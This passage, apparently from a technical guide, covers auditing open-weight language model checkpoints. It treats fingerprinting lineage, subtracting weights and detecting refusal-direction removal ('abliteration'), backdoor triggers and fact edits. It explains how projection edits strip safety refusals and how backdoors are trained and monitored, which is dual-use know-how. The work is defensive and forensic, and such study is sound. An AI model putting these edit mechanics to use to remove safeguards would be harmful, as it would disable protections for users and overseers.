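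Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for a standard 64-bit number to represent. These pairs included Code Llama and Llemma, a mathematics model with 750 billion tokens of further training, so the order of the units had survived training that nearly erased the cosine similarity. To check for false alarms, they also trained two models on the same data from different random weights. The p-values from the MLP weights ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, as expected for independent models.

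Reordering the hidden units defeats this version. A second version computes two pairings from different activations in the same MLP and compares them, since any reordering should change both in the same way. It has no guaranteed error rate, but its scores on the 141 independent model pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. It can also be applied to individual layers, and Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialise Llama 3.2 3B.

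A tiny p-value doesn't identify the parent, because two fine-tunes of the same base model are also related, and the test cannot distinguish them from a parent and its child.

### Comparing outputs

If the auditor can only query the candidate, they have to compare its answers with those of possible parents. The raw distance between two models' outputs is an unreliable sign of parentage. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's output probabilities were closer to those of the original Llama, which Meta trained independently, than to those of Code Llama, which was derived from Llama 2.

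*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares possible parents with control models. The test sends the same short random prompts to every model and counts how often the candidate's most likely next token matches that of each possible parent and each control. It identifies a parent only if its match rate is significantly higher than every other model's. Suppose the candidate matches one possible parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 300. The standard error of the difference is about 2.1 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is 4.7 standard errors, which chance would produce roughly once in a million trials.

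The study tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with at most 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the true parent relationships, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. Using more prompts reveals more relationships but also causes more mistakes, because the test begins to detect similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct findings fell to 55% on a set of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied set. An auditor checking a coding model therefore needs other coding models as controls. The study also assumes that nobody has disguised the candidate.

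### Newer tools

By 2026, researchers were reporting near-perfect results for identifying model families from weights. For instance, *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) made no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, and its computation takes under 30 seconds on one graphics card.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, combined several older measures into a public tool that compares a candidate with 37 base models. It reads 100–300 MB of a 7-billion-weight model instead of downloading all 15 GB. In a test with eight possible parents, it identified the right one for all 13 candidates and produced no false positives on 107 unrelated pairs, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 3%. The test left out wrong parents from the right family, which are the most likely to mislead an auditor who wants to subtract weights.

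Their tool shows each score beside the scores of unrelated models, partly because of a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group had reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. That correlation was hard to interpret until people could see that unrelated pairs typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

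Bin Adil and Aamir can also estimate each parent's share in a merged model. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so a least-squares fit can recover the shares if they are constrained to add up to one. For one merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. An auditor could use the estimated shares to rebuild the merge and subtract it from the candidate. But the fit can only assign shares to models on the auditor's list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent.

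*TokenPrint* (2026) describes an output-based fingerprint that needs 250 forward passes per model (a forward pass runs the model on one input) and works even when two models share no weights. A high score from such a method suggests a possible parent, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one whose weights can be subtracted from the checkpoint's.

### Robust and fragile fingerprints

Most of these methods grew out of ownership disputes, in which one company suspects another of relabelling its model. A fingerprint is useful in these disputes only if it survives whatever the relabeller does to the weights, a property called robustness. A match on a robust fingerprint is evidence of common ancestry, but not evidence that the candidate is free of tampering, because the fingerprint is meant to match even after an edit.

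A calculation shows how little a projection edit affects a robust fingerprint. The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions. If a residual writer spreads its output evenly, one direction r accounts for 1/4,096 of the matrix's squared size (the sum of its squared entries). Removing r completely leaves a cosine similarity with the original of

√(1 − 1/4,096) ≈ 0.9999

Even if r had ten times its even share, the cosine would be 0.9988. Harmless changes can lower it further. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 between Mistral 7B and an ordinary copy quantised to about four bits per weight. Their tool also classified one light fine-tune of Llama 2, with a cosine of 0.9998, as a quantised copy. It could easily classify a complete projection edit the same way.

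A fragile fingerprint is designed to break if the model changes even slightly. A file hash is the extreme case. Sensitive-sample fingerprinting, an early form for models on other people's servers, came from research on image classifiers. The owner searches for inputs that make the gradient of the output with respect to the weights as large as possible, because a small weight change Δ changes the output by approximately this gradient multiplied by Δ. The owner records the original model's answers to these inputs, then later sends the same inputs to the server and compares its answers.

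The small matrix W from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), shows why the choice of input matters. The projection edit removed the direction r = (0.6, 0.8), for which rᵀW = (5, 4). The input (4, −5) gives the output (12, −9) both before and after the edit. The input (5, 4), which has the same length, gives (15, 40) before and (−9.6, 7.2) after. An auditor who doesn't know r has to try several inputs and hope that the edit changes the output for some of them.

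This is harder with language models. The owner can't adjust their discrete input tokens in tiny steps, as with the pixels of an image, and small changes in the probabilities can go unnoticed when a server returns only text. Harmless quantisation also changes the outputs, so a fingerprint sensitive enough to break under a weak edit will probably break for many ordinary copies as well.

### Fingerprints that try to do both

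An ideal fingerprint for this audit would identify the model's family and reveal whether someone had removed the model's refusal behaviour. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, propose using the refusal direction as a fingerprint. They estimate it at each layer in the usual way, from the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts. They average these vectors over the middle 90% of layers and compare models by cosine similarity.

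In Xu and Sheng's main test, the fingerprint identified the right family for all 76 derivatives. Eight independently trained models had similarities close to zero with one another. Two published Llama 3 8B derivatives with their safety behaviour removed scored 0.47 and 0.50, which is low for a derivative but far above the scores of unrelated models. Xu and Sheng suggest that such a drop could be a forensic sign of tampering.

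A simplified calculation makes the drop plausible. Suppose 75% of the fingerprint's squared length lies along the direction that an editor removes. If the rest stays the same, the similarity falls to √0.25 = 0.5. An edit of strength 0.5 would lower it only to about 0.94, which is within the range Xu and Sheng measured for ordinary adapters (0.80–0.96), so a partial edit could go unnoticed.

Xu and Sheng's results don't support using the drop in score as a test on its own. They write that standard derivatives score above 0.80, but their table has merges at 0.67–0.79 and two of the seven fine-tuning results at 0.68 and 0.73. A pruned Llama 3.1 model scored only about 0.3 against its relatives, lower than either of the two models altered to remove their safety behaviour. Those two models derive from Llama 3, but the base model in the paper's list is Llama 3.1, and Xu and Sheng don't state which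 one they used for the comparison. If they used Llama 3.1, part of the drop may come from Meta's changes between the releases. Two altered models are also too few to estimate a detection rate.

Coslett (2026), in *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure*, reports much larger effects from measuring what Coslett calls a model's structural identity. Published checkpoints with their safety training removed, produced with several tools from two model families, deviated from the originals by 7.6 to more than 2,300 times the acceptance threshold. Coslett's company, Fall Risk AI, is seeking patents on the method, so independent replication would be especially valuable. The multiples are also hard to interpret by themselves, because a strict threshold makes every deviation look large and a harmless fine-tune may exceed it too. The auditor would need the same measurement for many harmless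 derivatives before treating even a very large multiple as evidence of an edit.

### Choosing among sibling releases

Once the family is known, the auditor still has to work out which release the checkpoint came from. A developer may have published a base model, an instruct model (the base after training to follow instructions) and later revisions of each, all with the same matrix shapes. Most lineage fingerprints barely distinguish them. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, for example, reports a tie when a candidate matches both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral 7B about equally well.

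*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) develops a finer measure, subspace alignment. It takes the 256 strongest output directions of each weight matrix and measures how far the corresponding sets in two models have rotated apart, counting only the worst-aligned directions and layers. A score of 1 means no rotation. The paper compares subspace alignment with four measures of overall similarity, including HuRef and AWM.

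| Models compared | Four overall measures | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version | 0.998–1.000 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and its instruct version | 0.998–1.000 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-4B and its instruct version | 0.998–0.999 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version | 0.997–0.999 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a fine-tune on 10% of a small instruction dataset | 0.998–1.000 | 0.976 |
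| Llama 3.1 8B and a fine-tune on the whole dataset | 0.998–1.000 | 0.889 |

A candidate that scores 0.98 against the instruct model and 0.8 against the base probably came from the instruct model. The score may be less reliable for an edited candidate, because it depends on the worst-aligned directions and removing one strong direction could greatly lower it. Chen and colleagues did not test projection edits.

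Hashing each matrix separately is simpler and often more conclusive. A Llama-type model with 32 layers has 224 large matrices in its attention and MLP blocks. If someone edited only the 64 residual writers, the other 160 will match those of the true parent, while a sibling with different training will match few or none. If the candidate was trained further after the edit, probably no release will match exactly, and the best available choice is the one with the smallest overall difference.

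Subtracting the wrong model by mistake, such as the base model from an edited instruct model, can hide the edit among the changes from instruction training. For example, if the base and instruct versions of a matrix have the same size and a cosine similarity of 0.999, the squared size of their difference is 0.2% of the matrix's own. The projection edit in the earlier calculation contributes about 0.024%. If the edit and the instruction training don't overlap, the edit makes up about 11% of the total squared difference. It may still stand out among the singular values because it is concentrated in one direction, but heavier instruction training or a weaker edit would make it harder to find.

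The same mistake can also make an unedited candidate look edited. An exact copy of a later revision will differ from the earlier one in many matrices, and if the developer made the revision by merging a low-rank adapter, the difference will even be low-rank. When two releases remain plausible, the auditor should compare the candidate with both and report both results. If the candidate is identical to one official release, its differences from the other came from the developer.

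## Comparing the weights with the original

Once the auditor knows which release a candidate came from, they can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine what is left. The work has five steps:

1. Align the two checkpoints, so that every matrix in the candidate has its counterpart in the reference, in the same orientation and number format.
2. Subtract each reference matrix from its counterpart to get the weight difference ΔW.
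3. List the matrices that changed and the size of each change.
4. Compute the singular values and directions of each difference.
5. Compare the leading directions across matrices and layers.

The auditor doesn't have to run the model for any of this, and the analysis takes little computation. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, which compares 23 altered copies of one of Google's open-weight models, reports that analyzing the weights of all 23 took 52 minutes without a graphics card.

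### Aligning the two checkpoints

Different software may give the same matrix different names, store it transposed or join several matrices into one, so the auditor first has to rename, transpose and split the tensors until they correspond. Tensors may also be missing, as in seven of the 23 Gemma copies, which contained 665 instead of 719. The missing ones belonged to layers 24 to 41, which share their key and value projections, and Abliterlitics describes copying them from Google's original as lossless. A script that treated them as zeros would wrongly report 54 large edits.

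The auditor should also convert both checkpoints to 32-bit numbers so that the subtraction adds no rounding of its own. The files usually store weights less precisely. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps only eight significant bits, so a small enough change to a weight is lost in rounding. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared successive post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the last two stages, 39% and 52% of the entries in the difference were exactly zero. Many exact zeros can therefore mean either that most weights were left alone or that a change was too small for the format to record.

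The two checkpoints may also order the hidden units inside each MLP differently. Subtraction then pairs the wrong rows and columns and gives a large, noisy difference. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights* that the size of this difference reveals the reordering. The auditor can then match the units by similarity, as in the independence test described earlier, and subtract again.

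The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is worth computing before interpreting the difference between them. Altaf found a similarity of 0.00 between the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B and the main revision of its published base model, which means that the two didn't start from the same random weights. The real parent appears to be a checkpoint on a separate branch, with a similarity of 0.995. The difference from the wrong parent still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update. It scored 0.077 on Altaf's preferred concentration measure, against 0.080 for the difference from the right parent and 0.336 for random noise.

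### Which matrices changed

The list of changed matrices often narrows down the kind of change before the auditor looks at any singular values. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter when a model is trained further with reinforcement learning. Full fine-tuning changed all the weights, including the token embeddings and output layer. The LoRA adapter left those two bit-for-bit identical to the base model, and its total change was about seven times smaller.

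Abliterlitics picked the 23 Gemma copies by popularity and recency and sorted them by which matrices differ from Google's release. Most of the copies were made by "abliteration", the community's name for removing a refusal direction.

| Copies | Tensors changed | Where the changes are |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21–29 | Attention output matrices only |
| 10 | 34–84 | Attention output and MLP down-projection matrices |
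| 1 | 89 | The same two kinds, plus attention queries and keys |
| 1 | 152 | MLP matrices and some per-layer gates |
| 4 | 294 | Seven kinds of tensor in all 42 layers |
| 4 | 345 or 381 | Twelve kinds of tensor across all 42 layers |

Thirteen of the 23 changed only residual writers, as expected from projection edits. But one can't tell from the list what an edit was for. One of the thirteen targeted the model's hedging on contested questions, and the edited model complied with 33.5% of harmful requests, hardly more than the original's 30.8%.

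Abliterlitics calls the four copies with 294 changed tensors full fine-tunes. But seven kinds of tensor in each of 42 layers account for all 294, leaving none for the embeddings, so merged LoRA adapters would explain the changes at least as well. The singular values of the weight differences would show which it was, since a rank-16 adapter leaves at most 16 above rounding error in each matrix.

Some other figures on the page also need correcting. It lists four clusters of identical weights, but in two of them the models share only a list of changed tensors. In one of those two, the average size of the changes differs by a factor of 7.5. The page gives the most downloaded copy 36 times the downloads of the runner-up, but its own counts, 796,331 and 55,337, give a factor of 14. It also describes two copies as bit-for-bit identical, although they complied with 397 and 394 of the same 400 harmful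 requests. Matching hashes would show that the weights are identical. If they are, the difference of three must come from the test runs.

The count of changed tensors also depends on a threshold. In three of the most heavily altered copies, most of the listed tensors barely changed and a few changed greatly. An auditor who records the size of each change along with its location can tell these cases apart.

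### The marks of a projection edit

For a projection edit of strength α along r, the weight difference is

ΔW = −α r(rᵀW)

Since this matrix has rank one, its singular value decomposition has a single term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and the auditor can match its parts to the parts of the edit:

- The output direction u₁ is r.
- The input direction v₁ is Wᵀr (the row rᵀW written as a column), scaled to length 1.
- The singular value σ₁ is α‖Wᵀr‖, where ‖ ‖ stands for a vector's length.

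The two directions are fixed only up to sign, because reversing both leaves the product unchanged. Since the auditor has the original W, they can compute ‖Wᵀr‖ and solve for the edit strength:

α = σ₁(ΔW) / ‖Wᵀr‖

With the small matrix from the first section, an auditor can use this method to recover the edit's direction and strength without knowing either in advance. W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and the edited matrix has rows (0, −2.4) and (0, 1.8). Subtracting W from the edited matrix gives a ΔW with rows (−3, −2.4) and (−4, −3.2). Both columns are multiples of (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). The squared entries of ΔW add up to 9 + 5.76 + 16 + 10.24 = 41. ΔW has only one nonzero singular value, so σ₁ = √41, or about 6.4. Wᵀr = (5, 4), whose length is also √41, so α = 1. For the half-strength edit, every entry of ΔW is half as large, so σ₁ is √41/2 and α is 0.5.

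In a real model, the editor usually applies the same r to many matrices, so u₁ should recur in all of them. Chance agreement is very unlikely, because two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3 8B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. To check all 64 residual writers at once, the auditor can use their leading output directions as the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values. If the directions are all the same, the largest singular value is √64 = 8. If they are random, all the singular values are close to 1.

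Ordinary training can also produce shared directions. Altaf found that in late layers, the top directions of several fine-tuning updates aligned with output token frequency, whatever the training data. A shared direction is therefore stronger evidence of an edit when it also appears in early and middle layers and when the agreement is nearly exact.

The input side gives a more specific check. Once the auditor has u₁, they can predict v₁ from the original matrix, because v₁ must point along Wᵀu₁. For each MLP down-projection matrix in Llama 3 8B, v₁ contains 14,336 numbers, none of which the editor was free to choose. Together, one direction of 4,096 numbers and 64 strengths account for changes to about 2.4 billion weights. The auditor can apply this reconstructed edit to the reference and subtract the result from the candidate. If only rounding error remains, it is hard to think of another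 explanation for the changes.

The prediction also shows whether the edit weakened or strengthened r. If the edit removed r, the row rᵀΔW points the opposite way from rᵀW. If the two rows point the same way, the editor amplified r, as someone might do to make a model refuse more.

Some edits lack some of these marks. Some tools estimate a separate direction for each layer, in which case u₁ recurs only within a layer, or not at all if the tool edits one matrix per layer. The link between u₁ and v₁ still holds in each matrix. If the editor removes several directions, the difference has several singular values, and its output directions may be mixtures of the ones the editor chose, so the auditor has to compare the spaces they span. If someone projects r out of a matrix that reads from the residual stream, the difference becomes −α(Wr)rᵀ and r appears on the input side. The auditor should check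 both sides, as the Gemma copy with edits only in MLP matrices and gates shows.

### Why a rank-one difference is not enough

A simple way to summarise a difference is its rank-one energy share,

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

which is the part of the difference's squared size that lies in its strongest direction. For an exact projection edit the share is 1. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, uses its average over the middle layers as one half of a test for refusal removal. On its own it separated refusal-edited models from harmless derivatives with an AUROC of 0.90, but it also flagged harmless low-rank changes.

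Full fine-tuning is easy to distinguish this way. In Altaf's fine-tunes of two small models on instructions, Wikipedia and code, the strongest direction held 4–10% of the energy on average, against about 0.6% for random noise. Text with scrambled word order gave the most concentrated updates, up to 21%. The rest of the energy is spread widely. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) found that the strongest 128 of 2,048 directions held only 27–30% of the energy in the MLP updates of a 3-billion-weight model. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that full fine-tuning on code gave differences with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) examined the released chat versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B and found differences of full or nearly full rank everywhere except in Gemma's token embeddings, so a low-rank difference in an embedding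 table can be ordinary.

A LoRA adapter adds a product of two thin matrices, and as *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) notes, the resulting difference has at most as many nonzero singular values as the adapter's rank. A rank-one adapter therefore has an energy share of exactly 1, the same as a projection edit, so an auditor relying on energy share would flag it too. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a rank-one adapter that covers all 448 projection matrices of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and recovers most of the reasoning gains of full fine-tuning. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), a rank-one adapter for spatial reasoning with 676,416 trainable numbers solved all 128 problems on one test and 196 to 199 of 200 on another. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports rank-one adapters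 on the MLP down-projection of a single layer, which would leave the same list of changed matrices as a ROME edit.

The input direction can distinguish a trained adapter from a projection edit. Suppose training adds an adapter to the matrix W above, and the difference has rows (1, 2) and (0, 0). Its energy share is 1. Its output direction is u₁ = (1, 0), and its input direction is (1, 2) scaled to length 1, or (0.45, 0.89). For a projection edit, the cosine similarity between the input direction and Wᵀu₁ = (3, 0) would be 1 or −1, but here it is only 0.45. Unrelated directions often have a cosine similarity this large in two dimensions, but in a matrix with 14,336 inputs it would typically be within about 0.01 of zero.

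Zhong and Raghunathan show that if gradient descent fits a matrix to a single input vector, the total change has rank one and its input direction is that vector. The input side of a trained change therefore depends on the data that passed through the matrix, while the input direction of a projection edit, Wᵀr, is computed from the matrix itself. The two can overlap, because an adapter trained to stop a model refusing would learn mostly from inputs that push the output along the refusal direction r, and these probably resemble Wᵀr to some extent. In that case the similarity should be moderate, not near 1. An adapter also learns a separate output direction for each matrix, so the same direction need not recur throughout the model.

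A ROME edit does not match the prediction either, because the input side of its difference comes from the subject's key k\*, not from W. In the earlier example of a ROME edit to W, the difference had rows (−2, 0) and (2, 0), so its input direction is (1, 0). The cosine similarity between this direction and the prediction Wᵀu₁ is about 0.2.

Merging and quantisation are less likely to cause confusion. Averaging the reference with a fine-tuned model halves the fine-tune's difference from the reference but leaves its energy share unchanged. If the other model is a projection-edited copy at full strength, the average is a projection edit with α = 0.5, and all the marks remain. Quantisation errors behave roughly like random noise. According to Altaf's formula, the strongest direction in a random m × n matrix holds an energy share of about (√m + √n)²/(mn). For an MLP down-projection matrix in Llama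 3 8B, that is 0.06%.

| Change | Rank-one energy share | Same output direction in many matrices? | Does W predict the input direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection edit, one direction | 1 | Yes, unless the editor chose one per layer | Yes |
| ROME edit | 1 | Only one matrix changes | No |
| Merged rank-one adapter | 1 | Not normally | No |
| Full fine-tuning | About 4–10% in Altaf's main runs | Partly, in late layers | No |
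| Merge with a fine-tuned model | As for the fine-tune | As for the fine-tune | No |
| Quantisation | Well under 1% | No | No |

The last column can mislead an auditor who reads it alone. If someone shrinks a whole matrix by 1%, then ΔW = −0.01W, and the prediction holds for every output direction even though the edit removes no particular direction. The difference has full rank in that case, so the energy share rules out a projection edit. *Cleave* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) reports that a reference-based audit of this type found every edited model with no false alarms among 44 public checkpoints.

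### Rounding, rescaling and further training

Most edited files have been changed again since the edit, so the marks it left are no longer exact. How much this matters depends on the size of the edit. As calculated earlier, removing one direction from a Llama-sized matrix that spreads its output evenly changes the matrix's squared size by 1/4,096, or about 0.024%. Rounding to bf16 adds an error about a hundred times smaller, so an edited 16-bit file still has an energy share near 1.

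Storage in four bits is much rougher. Bin Adil and Aamir's cosine similarity of 0.998 between a model and its four-bit copy implies an error of about 0.4% of the squared size, some 16 times as large as the edit. The energy share then falls from 100% to about 6%, within the range of ordinary fine-tuning. But the error is spread over thousands of directions, the strongest of which holds only 0.06% of its energy. The edit lies in a single direction and has about a hundred times the squared size of that strongest noise direction, so r still stands out clearly as the leading direction. The edit's squared size scales with α², so at a strength near 0.1 it would be only about as large as the strongest noise direction in a single matrix. This estimate treats the errors as random. Real quantisation tools round weights in blocks with a common scale, which can leave patterns in the error, so it is safer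 to quantise an unedited copy with the same tool and examine how it differs from the original.

Some editors rescale each row of the matrix after the projection to restore its original length. The half-strength edit of W has rows (1.5, −1.2) and (2, 3.4). Rescaling them to their original lengths gives (2.34, −1.87) and (3.25, 5.52). The difference from W now has rank two, its energy share is 84%, and its leading output direction is no longer close to r. A matrix with only two rows exaggerates the effect. With thousands of rows, each one normally loses a tiny part of its length, so the scaling factors stay close to 1 and r remains the leading direction unless a few rows contain most of it. The rescaling can also be detected from the row lengths, because each row has changed but is exactly as long as before, apart from rounding, and nothing in ordinary training would keep the lengths so constant.

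Fine-tuning after the edit does more to hide it. Altaf measured seven official base-to-instruct updates at 1–13% of the size of the weights. A 1% update adds only 0.01% of the weights' squared size to the difference, so the projection edit still makes up about 70% of the difference's squared size. A 10% update adds 1%. If the update's strongest direction holds 4.2% of that 1%, as in one of Altaf's runs, it is larger than the edit, and r is no longer the strongest direction in the difference.

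The auditor can still look for an edit along a refusal direction r. They can estimate r from the reference model's activations, as an editor would, and compare the row rᵀΔW with rᵀW. Only about 1/4,096 of a general fine-tuning update falls along any one direction, so even after the 10% update, the edit's part of that row would be about a hundred times larger in squared size than the fine-tune's. The comparison is harder to interpret if the later training was also about refusals. It also requires a good guess at r, which the auditor won't have for an edit with some other purpose.

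In a similar case, Hurtado compared a refusal-edited Qwen3 instruct model with the base model instead of the instruct model. This choice of comparison, rather than further training of the candidate, added the instruct training to the weight difference, and the average energy share fell from 1.0 to 0.77.

### Monitoring the changed directions

After finding a direction, the auditor still needs to learn what it does. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, monitors directions while the model runs. It takes the 20 strongest output directions of the difference in each residual writer, or 40 per layer. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations. WeightWatch flags any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range. Harmless inputs are flagged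 less often as the record grows. If n harmless inputs are all drawn in the same way, the chance that the newest one sets a new low or high for a given direction is 2/n.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase in the prompt switches on. They state that WeightWatch flagged 93–100% of triggered completions across nine combinations of training method and trigger type, but their detailed results support this for only eight. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several alternative triggers, it flagged 66.67%. They suspect that two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations. When they repeated the training with unusual words as triggers, the rate was still only 69.70%, so this can hardly be the whole explanation. The false positive rate was below 1% in all nine combinations.

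WeightWatch was built for fine-tuned models, and its monitor isn't well suited to projection edits. Fine-tuning typically adds a new output along some direction, and that output spikes when the trigger appears. A complete projection edit stops the model from writing along r, so the activations have almost no component along r for any prompt and stay within the normal range. A fact edit should be easier to detect, because the edited matrix writes an unusual vector whenever the subject of the fact comes up, but Zhong and Raghunathan did not test one.

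Researchers can also use the same recordings to describe a direction. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million transcripts through three instruct models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the highest- and lowest-scoring transcripts for each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two for OLMo and Llama. In a follow-up test with 50 prompts, Qwen used emoji in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

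### Decoding directions into tokens

An auditor can interpret a direction with less work, and without transcripts, by finding which words it makes the model more likely to produce. The last matrix of a language model turns the final residual vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying that matrix to a singular direction instead gives a ranked list of tokens. Since the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, the auditor decodes both the direction and its negative.

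This shortcut, the logit lens, ignores everything later layers would do to the direction. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) therefore also tried two corrections, the J-lens and the J++-lens. Each multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final residual vector, and the J++-lens estimate is less noisy. The researchers trained backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, subtracted the base model's weights and decoded the four strongest output directions of every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream.

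One backdoor made the model mention whales whenever the prompt contained a certain string. In the combined list for all layers from the ninth onward, the highest-ranked whale word was 28th with the logit lens and first with the J++-lens, out of 72,558 candidate words. In eleven of twelve settings, the J++-lens put a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten. But Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would see "whale" at the top of the list, with "the", "for" and "s" just below it, and would have to decide which of these were related to a hidden behaviour.

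The method decodes only the matrices that write to the residual stream. When Petrowitsch and colleagues confined the whale training to matrices that read from it, the best whale word fell to 261st place. All twelve settings used the same 4-billion-weight model, and the backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data, far more than in a realistic attack. None of the settings involved a closed-form edit. The decoding step should also work on such edits, because a projection edit provides a much cleaner direction than fine-tuning does, but the success rate may differ.

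Petrowitsch and colleagues' control models matter most for an audit of refusal. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger word, and decoding the difference gave high ranks to words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". The researchers then trained a control on the same prompts to always refuse. In the LoRA version, the refusal words ranked just as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The words therefore indicate that a change affects refusal, but not whether training weakened or reinforced it. For a projection edit, an auditor can determine this from the weights by comparing the direction of rᵀΔW with that of rᵀW, but a trained change requires testing how the model behaves.

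## Looking for a removed direction without the original

An auditor who has no original to subtract has to look for the edit inside the candidate itself. A projection edit at full strength leaves a trace there. As the first section showed, an edit of strength α multiplies the output along r by 1 − α, which at α = 1 gives

rᵀW′ = 0

The edited matrix's output has no component along r for any input. If the original matrix had full row rank, meaning its outputs could point anywhere in the residual stream, the edit lowers the rank by one and the smallest singular value falls to zero. In the small matrix from the first section, the singular values went from 6.7 and 2.2 to 3 and 0.

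A single matrix could write nothing along some direction by accident, but an editor who wants to remove r from the whole residual stream has to remove it from every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embedding table. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows that editing all of these matrices has the same effect as removing r from the stream after every block at inference time.

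Only edits that remove a direction leave this trace. A ROME edit adds an output without removing a direction, so detecting it requires other tests.

### A worked example

An MLP down-projection matrix in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. Suppose that its entries were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a large random matrix with m rows, n columns and standard deviation s, the smallest singular value is close to

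s(√n − √m) = 0.02 × (119.7 − 64) ≈ 1.11

The largest is close to s(√n + √m), or 3.67, and the output along a typical direction is s√n, or 2.39.

A full-strength edit would reduce the output along r to exactly zero if the file could store exact numbers. Saving the matrix in bf16 adds a rounding error to each entry. These errors have a standard deviation of about 0.000033, so along r they add up to

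0.000033 × 119.7 ≈ 0.0040

The smallest singular value is slightly lower, about 0.0034, because tilting the direction very slightly away from r cancels part of the rounding error. By either measure, the value is roughly 300 times smaller than before the edit.

This works because the matrix is much wider than it is tall. The attention output matrix in the same model is 4,096 by 4,096, so the formula gives a smallest singular value of 0.02 × (64 − 64) = 0. A more exact result for square random matrices puts the typical value near 0.0002, which is still small enough that an unedited square matrix can look edited.

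The example is also idealised, because trained matrices aren't random. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) notes that the singular values of larger networks depart from the random-matrix pattern and are often heavy-tailed, with a few values far above the rest. The test depends on the smallest singular values, and random-matrix theory doesn't determine those for a trained model. Training may leave some output directions almost unused, and an unedited matrix could then have a smallest singular value far below 1.11, so the auditor has to learn what is normal from unedited models.

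### Stacking the residual writers

Examining all the residual writers together solves the problem with square matrices and makes use of the fact that the edited ones share a direction. The test has five steps:

1. Divide each writer by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so that the largest matrices don't dominate.
2. Place the writers side by side to form one very wide matrix.
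3. Find the output direction u along which this matrix puts out least. It belongs to the smallest singular value.
4. Compare the output along u with the output along the next-weakest directions, and with the weakest direction in unedited models of the same design.
5. Measure the output along u in each writer separately, to see which ones lack it.

For Llama 3 8B, the wide matrix would be 4,096 × 589,824, but the auditor doesn't have to build it. Summing WWᵀ over the normalised writers gives a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and u is the eigenvector of that matrix with the smallest eigenvalue.

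A convenient score for a direction u is

S(u) = average over writers of d‖uᵀW‖² / ‖W‖²

where d is the width of the residual stream and ‖W‖ is the overall size of W. An average direction scores 1. If all 64 writers in Llama 3 8B were random, the weakest direction would score about 0.8. After a full-strength edit saved in bf16, r would score about 0.000003, while the next-weakest direction would stay near 0.8. That gap comes from the candidate itself, so it gives the auditor something to go on even without a collection of unedited models.

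The fifth step matters because some editors change only a subset of the writers. Three of the 23 Gemma copies described earlier differ from Google's release only in their attention output matrices. If an edit removes r from half of the writers, the average score along r is about 0.5 instead of 0. The auditor can then repeat the test on the attention matrices alone, the MLP matrices alone, or a block of neighbouring layers, but each extra search increases the chance of a false alarm.

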